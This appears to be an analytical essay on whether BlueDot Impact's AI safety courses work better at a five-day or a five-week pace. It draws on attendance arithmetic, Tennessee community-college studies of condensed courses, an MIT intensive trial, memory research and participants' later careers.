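BlueDot does not appear to have published attendance or completion figures for the Fast-Tracks or for either pace of AGI Strategy, so their attendance can't be compared with that of the June 2024 alignment round, in which 67% attended the last learning session.

Comparing the courses by the number of certificates awarded would be misleading, because Fast-Track participants could not miss any discussions, while the March 2024 course allowed some absences, and more for people who submitted a decent project. Suppose people on both courses have a 90% chance of making any given session. Then 59% would attend all five sessions of the short course, while 85% would attend at least six of the seven on the long course. A larger share of equally reliable people would therefore earn certificates on the long course, even before counting those who qualified through a project. For AGI Strategy,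 BlueDot Impact offers a certificate to participants who "complete the course", but the course page doesn't define completion.

Participants also choose their own pace, and those who can clear a week for the five-day version might well be more likely to finish a course at any pace.

Participants are less likely to be interrupted during the five-day course, but they miss more of it when they are. If everyone had a 10% chance each week of an illness or a crisis at work that stopped them studying, 10% of people on the five-day course would lose all five sessions. On the five-week course, 41% would lose at least one session, but almost nobody would lose all five. The average loss would be half a session either way, but on the five-day course it would fall entirely on a few people, who would drop out. Participants can also reduce the risk by choosing a quiet week, which is easier to find than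 five in a row.

Attendance seemed somewhat better in the effective altruism group's one-week courses, but someone with an unexpected problem that week was more likely to drop out altogether, whereas on a weekly course they might have missed only one session. This is only an impression, because the organiser kept poor attendance records.

A single absence is also harder to make up on the five-day course. On the weekly courses, people could switch groups, and BlueDot asked anyone who still missed a whole week to catch up with their facilitator, according to BlueDot Impact's *Policies*. Someone who misses Tuesday now has to catch up while doing Wednesday's five hours. The effective altruism organiser recommended keeping Wednesday free for this reason, but BlueDot's five units fill all five days.

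### Condensed courses in Tennessee

The best evidence on the effects of compressing college courses comes from Tennessee. *Fast Track to Success?* (Matheny, Dell and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 3.1 million enrolments by 338,000 students at the state's 13 community colleges. It compared courses of six to eight weeks with courses of 14 to 16 weeks that covered the same amount of material.

Better students might prefer one format, so the researchers compared each student's results in condensed courses with the same student's results in full-length ones. They also adjusted for subject, college, term and whether the teaching was online. In a second analysis, they predicted who would take a condensed course from the share of that course the college had previously offered in condensed form, which students couldn't control. Interviews were also somewhat reassuring, because students said they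 chose courses by timetable and degree requirements, and some found out that a course was condensed only after it had started.

| Outcome | Full-length courses | Change in condensed courses | Change without Chattanooga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 77.1% | +4.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Failed | 15.9% | −1.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Withdrew | 6.5% | −3.2 points | −2.8 points |

The rise in passes was slightly larger in the second analysis, at 5.6 points. The last column leaves out Chattanooga State, which had adopted condensed courses most widely and had by far the largest gains. At the other colleges, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer withdrawals. This is encouraging for BlueDot, since people who didn't finish its long courses also failed to do so mainly because they stopped attending.

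Grades also rose, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. They are weaker evidence because instructors said they marked condensed courses more leniently, and one described B papers turning into A papers.

The team interviewed 44 students and 27 instructors at three of the colleges. Many students felt more focused, partly because they were taking fewer courses at once. They also described more stress and little chance of catching up after an absence. A BlueDot participant who keeps the week free might gain the same focus, but one who adds 25 hours of study to a full-time job would mostly experience more stress.

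These results apply only loosely to BlueDot. A condensed college course roughly doubles the weekly hours, while BlueDot's five-day pace multiplies them by five. College students also earn credits towards a degree, which gives them a reason to stay that people on a free, ungraded course don't have. The research has little bearing on BlueDot's move from twelve weeks to five, because BlueDot kept the course at five hours a week and removed material.

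BlueDot also teaches online, where the college results are worse. Linden reports that in California and Virginia, shortening an in-person course raised the pass rate by 2.2 to 2.8 points, while shortening an online course lowered it by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Of the two online declines, only California's was statistically significant. The difference may be because in-person students benefit from having to get to campus for fewer weeks, or because many online students already work at their own speed, so the official pace matters less to them. BlueDot's participants study at home but have to join live calls, so they are somewhere between the two groups.

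Older students also gained less from shortened courses. In Virginia, pass rates rose by 1.7 points for students aged 25 or over and by 3.3 points for younger ones. But Barstow Community College in California moved most of its teaching from 18-week to nine-week courses after online students reported withdrawing because their courses felt too long.

### How much people remember

In June 2022, a group at MIT tried the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment syllabus at an even faster pace, covering seven of its eight weeks in three days. *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days. Here's how it went* describes the method. When the syllabus allowed 30 minutes for a reading, participants skimmed it for six minutes and discussed it for 13. Three to six people took part at a time, and the five who stayed to the end all said they got what they wanted.

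All the participants already knew something about AI safety, and the organisers thought the pace would have been impossible without some background. The group had planned to work until 6 p.m. each day but was exhausted by about 3. The organisers concluded that people could concentrate this hard for only five to six hours a day. The five-day version of AGI Strategy takes five hours a day, just within that limit, but BlueDot's governance course takes six to seven.

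Satisfied participants haven't necessarily learned much. *Too Much Learning and Teaching?*, Ársælsson's review of research on intensive teaching, found that students struggle to judge how much they have learned. Their ratings of teaching have little or no correlation with their learning, so the MIT group's verdict and BlueDot's testimonials are weak evidence of learning. Ársælsson found more studies reporting benefits from intensive teaching than drawbacks, but few of them measured learning well. Universities often changed their teaching methods along with the timetable, so it is hard to tell which change produced the benefits. Some studies also reported overload and superficial learning.

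The MIT organisers' main worry was that participants would forget what they had crammed. People remember material for longer if they study it in several sessions spread over time than if they study it for the same number of hours all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect.

This seems to favour five weeks over five days to the extent that later units make people recall earlier ones. Spacing helps most when people return to the same material, and each BlueDot unit covers a new topic. A participant who draws on the third unit's risks while discussing strategies in the fourth has to recall them after about a week on the five-week course. On the five-day course the gap is a day, so recalling them is easier and probably does less to fix them in memory. What people do after the course may matter more than the schedule. Someone who finishes in five days and uses the ideas in a project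 a month later could remember more than someone who takes five weeks and then stops.

Data from Virginia's colleges offer a rough test of retention, because students who forget material should do worse in later courses. Students who took a shortened in-person course in their first term were 3.6 percentage points more likely to take and pass another course in the same field, while those who took a shortened online course were 1.6 points less likely. Linden saw no clear evidence across the three states that students retained less from shortened courses, but even a seven-week course leaves far more time between sessions than a five-day one.

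### Time for ideas to settle

The shorter format also gives people less time to decide whether they believe an argument, which is different from remembering it. In AGI Strategy, newcomers consider whether AI could cause a catastrophe and whether they might change careers because of it. With a week between discussions, they can look up objections, talk to friends outside the course and come back with doubts, but with only a day they mostly hear from the course and each other. Some may reject an idea they would have accepted with more time, and others may go along with the group and regret it later.

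For this reason, the MIT organisers were unsure about intensive courses for newcomers. They recommended the format mainly for people who already knew the basics, but BlueDot offers it to newcomers. None of the trials measured whether participants' views lasted.

A short course can leave questions open if it is a first step. Participants can take AGI Strategy in a week, think about it for a month, and then decide whether to apply for a longer course. BlueDot planned for people to continue into its follow-on courses or its incubator.

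But this works only if people take the next step. In the effective altruism group, 82 people finished the first four sessions, and 51 of them (62%) also finished the other four. The share ranged from 30% in a round that started with an intensive week to 83% in a weekly round. Most of those who put off the second half never came back, even when they had seemed enthusiastic. A weekly group can keep meeting, whereas people who cleared one week for a course have to find time again. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published how many AGI Strategy participants take a second course, or whether this depends on their pace.

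### Discussion, friendships and projects

Jones reports that participants in the June 2024 alignment round told BlueDot that discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. AGI Strategy includes ten hours of discussion at either pace, so the pace mainly affects what happens between calls. Members of a five-day group have little time to drop out, but they have to be ready for the next call within a day. Members of a five-week group have more time to get to know each other outside the calls, though not every group uses it. On the March 2024 course, Jones found that some cohorts shared resources and arranged to meet in person, while others wrote to each other about little except joining the calls.

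Students in Tennessee had mixed experiences as well. One told Matheny and colleagues that classmates opened up sooner because they had only seven weeks together. Another, who was training to be a paralegal, had hardly any time to talk to the other students.

Slower courses also leave room for extra work. A participant in one of the older weekly courses often prepared for longer than the syllabus suggested and felt that the additional hours kept helping. Someone already studying five hours a day can't easily add more.

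A short course can still lead to a project. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, finished the AGI Strategy course with a plan to detect disease outbreaks in places without wastewater monitoring, and publicly asked for collaborators and funding. A software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on interpretability, the study of AI systems' inner workings, changed what they were working on. People who write publicly about a course are probably happier with it than most, so these accounts don't show how often such results occur.

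A typical participant may lose little skill without the old project phase. After the June 2024 round, Jones thought that participants had picked up knowledge very well, and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, but Jones was less impressed by their skills. Judging by the projects, most people's ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones had improved only from "poor" to "okay". The loss is greater for participants like the 28% who submitted a highly rated project, because it gave them a piece of work to show an employer.

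### Careers

BlueDot's most detailed career figures come from its long 2022 alignment course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the 342 people offered places (5%) were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. By early 2024, 123 were working on it roughly full-time (36%, though BlueDot gives 37%). Staff looked each person up online and sent a survey. BlueDot's original headline described these people as having an impact, but it changed the wording after readers objected that working in a field is not the same thing.

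The course may not have caused the whole increase of 105 people. When they applied, 85 of them had already said they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. That is at most 6% of the people offered places.

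BlueDot had no comparison group, although it could have followed up the 108 applicants it turned down. They were presumably weaker candidates, but their careers would have given some idea of how many people found work in a growing field without the course. BlueDot also had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so it couldn't check whether people who stayed to the end did better than those who left after a few weeks. That comparison would have come closest to showing whether the course's length mattered, though people who stay are usually more motivated to begin with.

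BlueDot Impact now says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role there, explain how it calculated the figure, or give the number of graduates or separate figures for each course and pace. It is also unclear whether the 25% includes people who were already in such roles.

The 25% and 37% aren't directly comparable because BlueDot measured them differently. The 25% covers six months and counts only people who completed a course, while the 37% covers about two years and includes everyone offered a place. BlueDot also gives its graduates more help now, including in-person programmes and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving their jobs to enter the field, so some of the 25% may owe their new role more to that help than to the course. Separate figures for the five-day and five-week versions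 of AGI Strategy would allow a fairer comparison because the content is the same, though people who can clear a whole week may also find it easier to change jobs.
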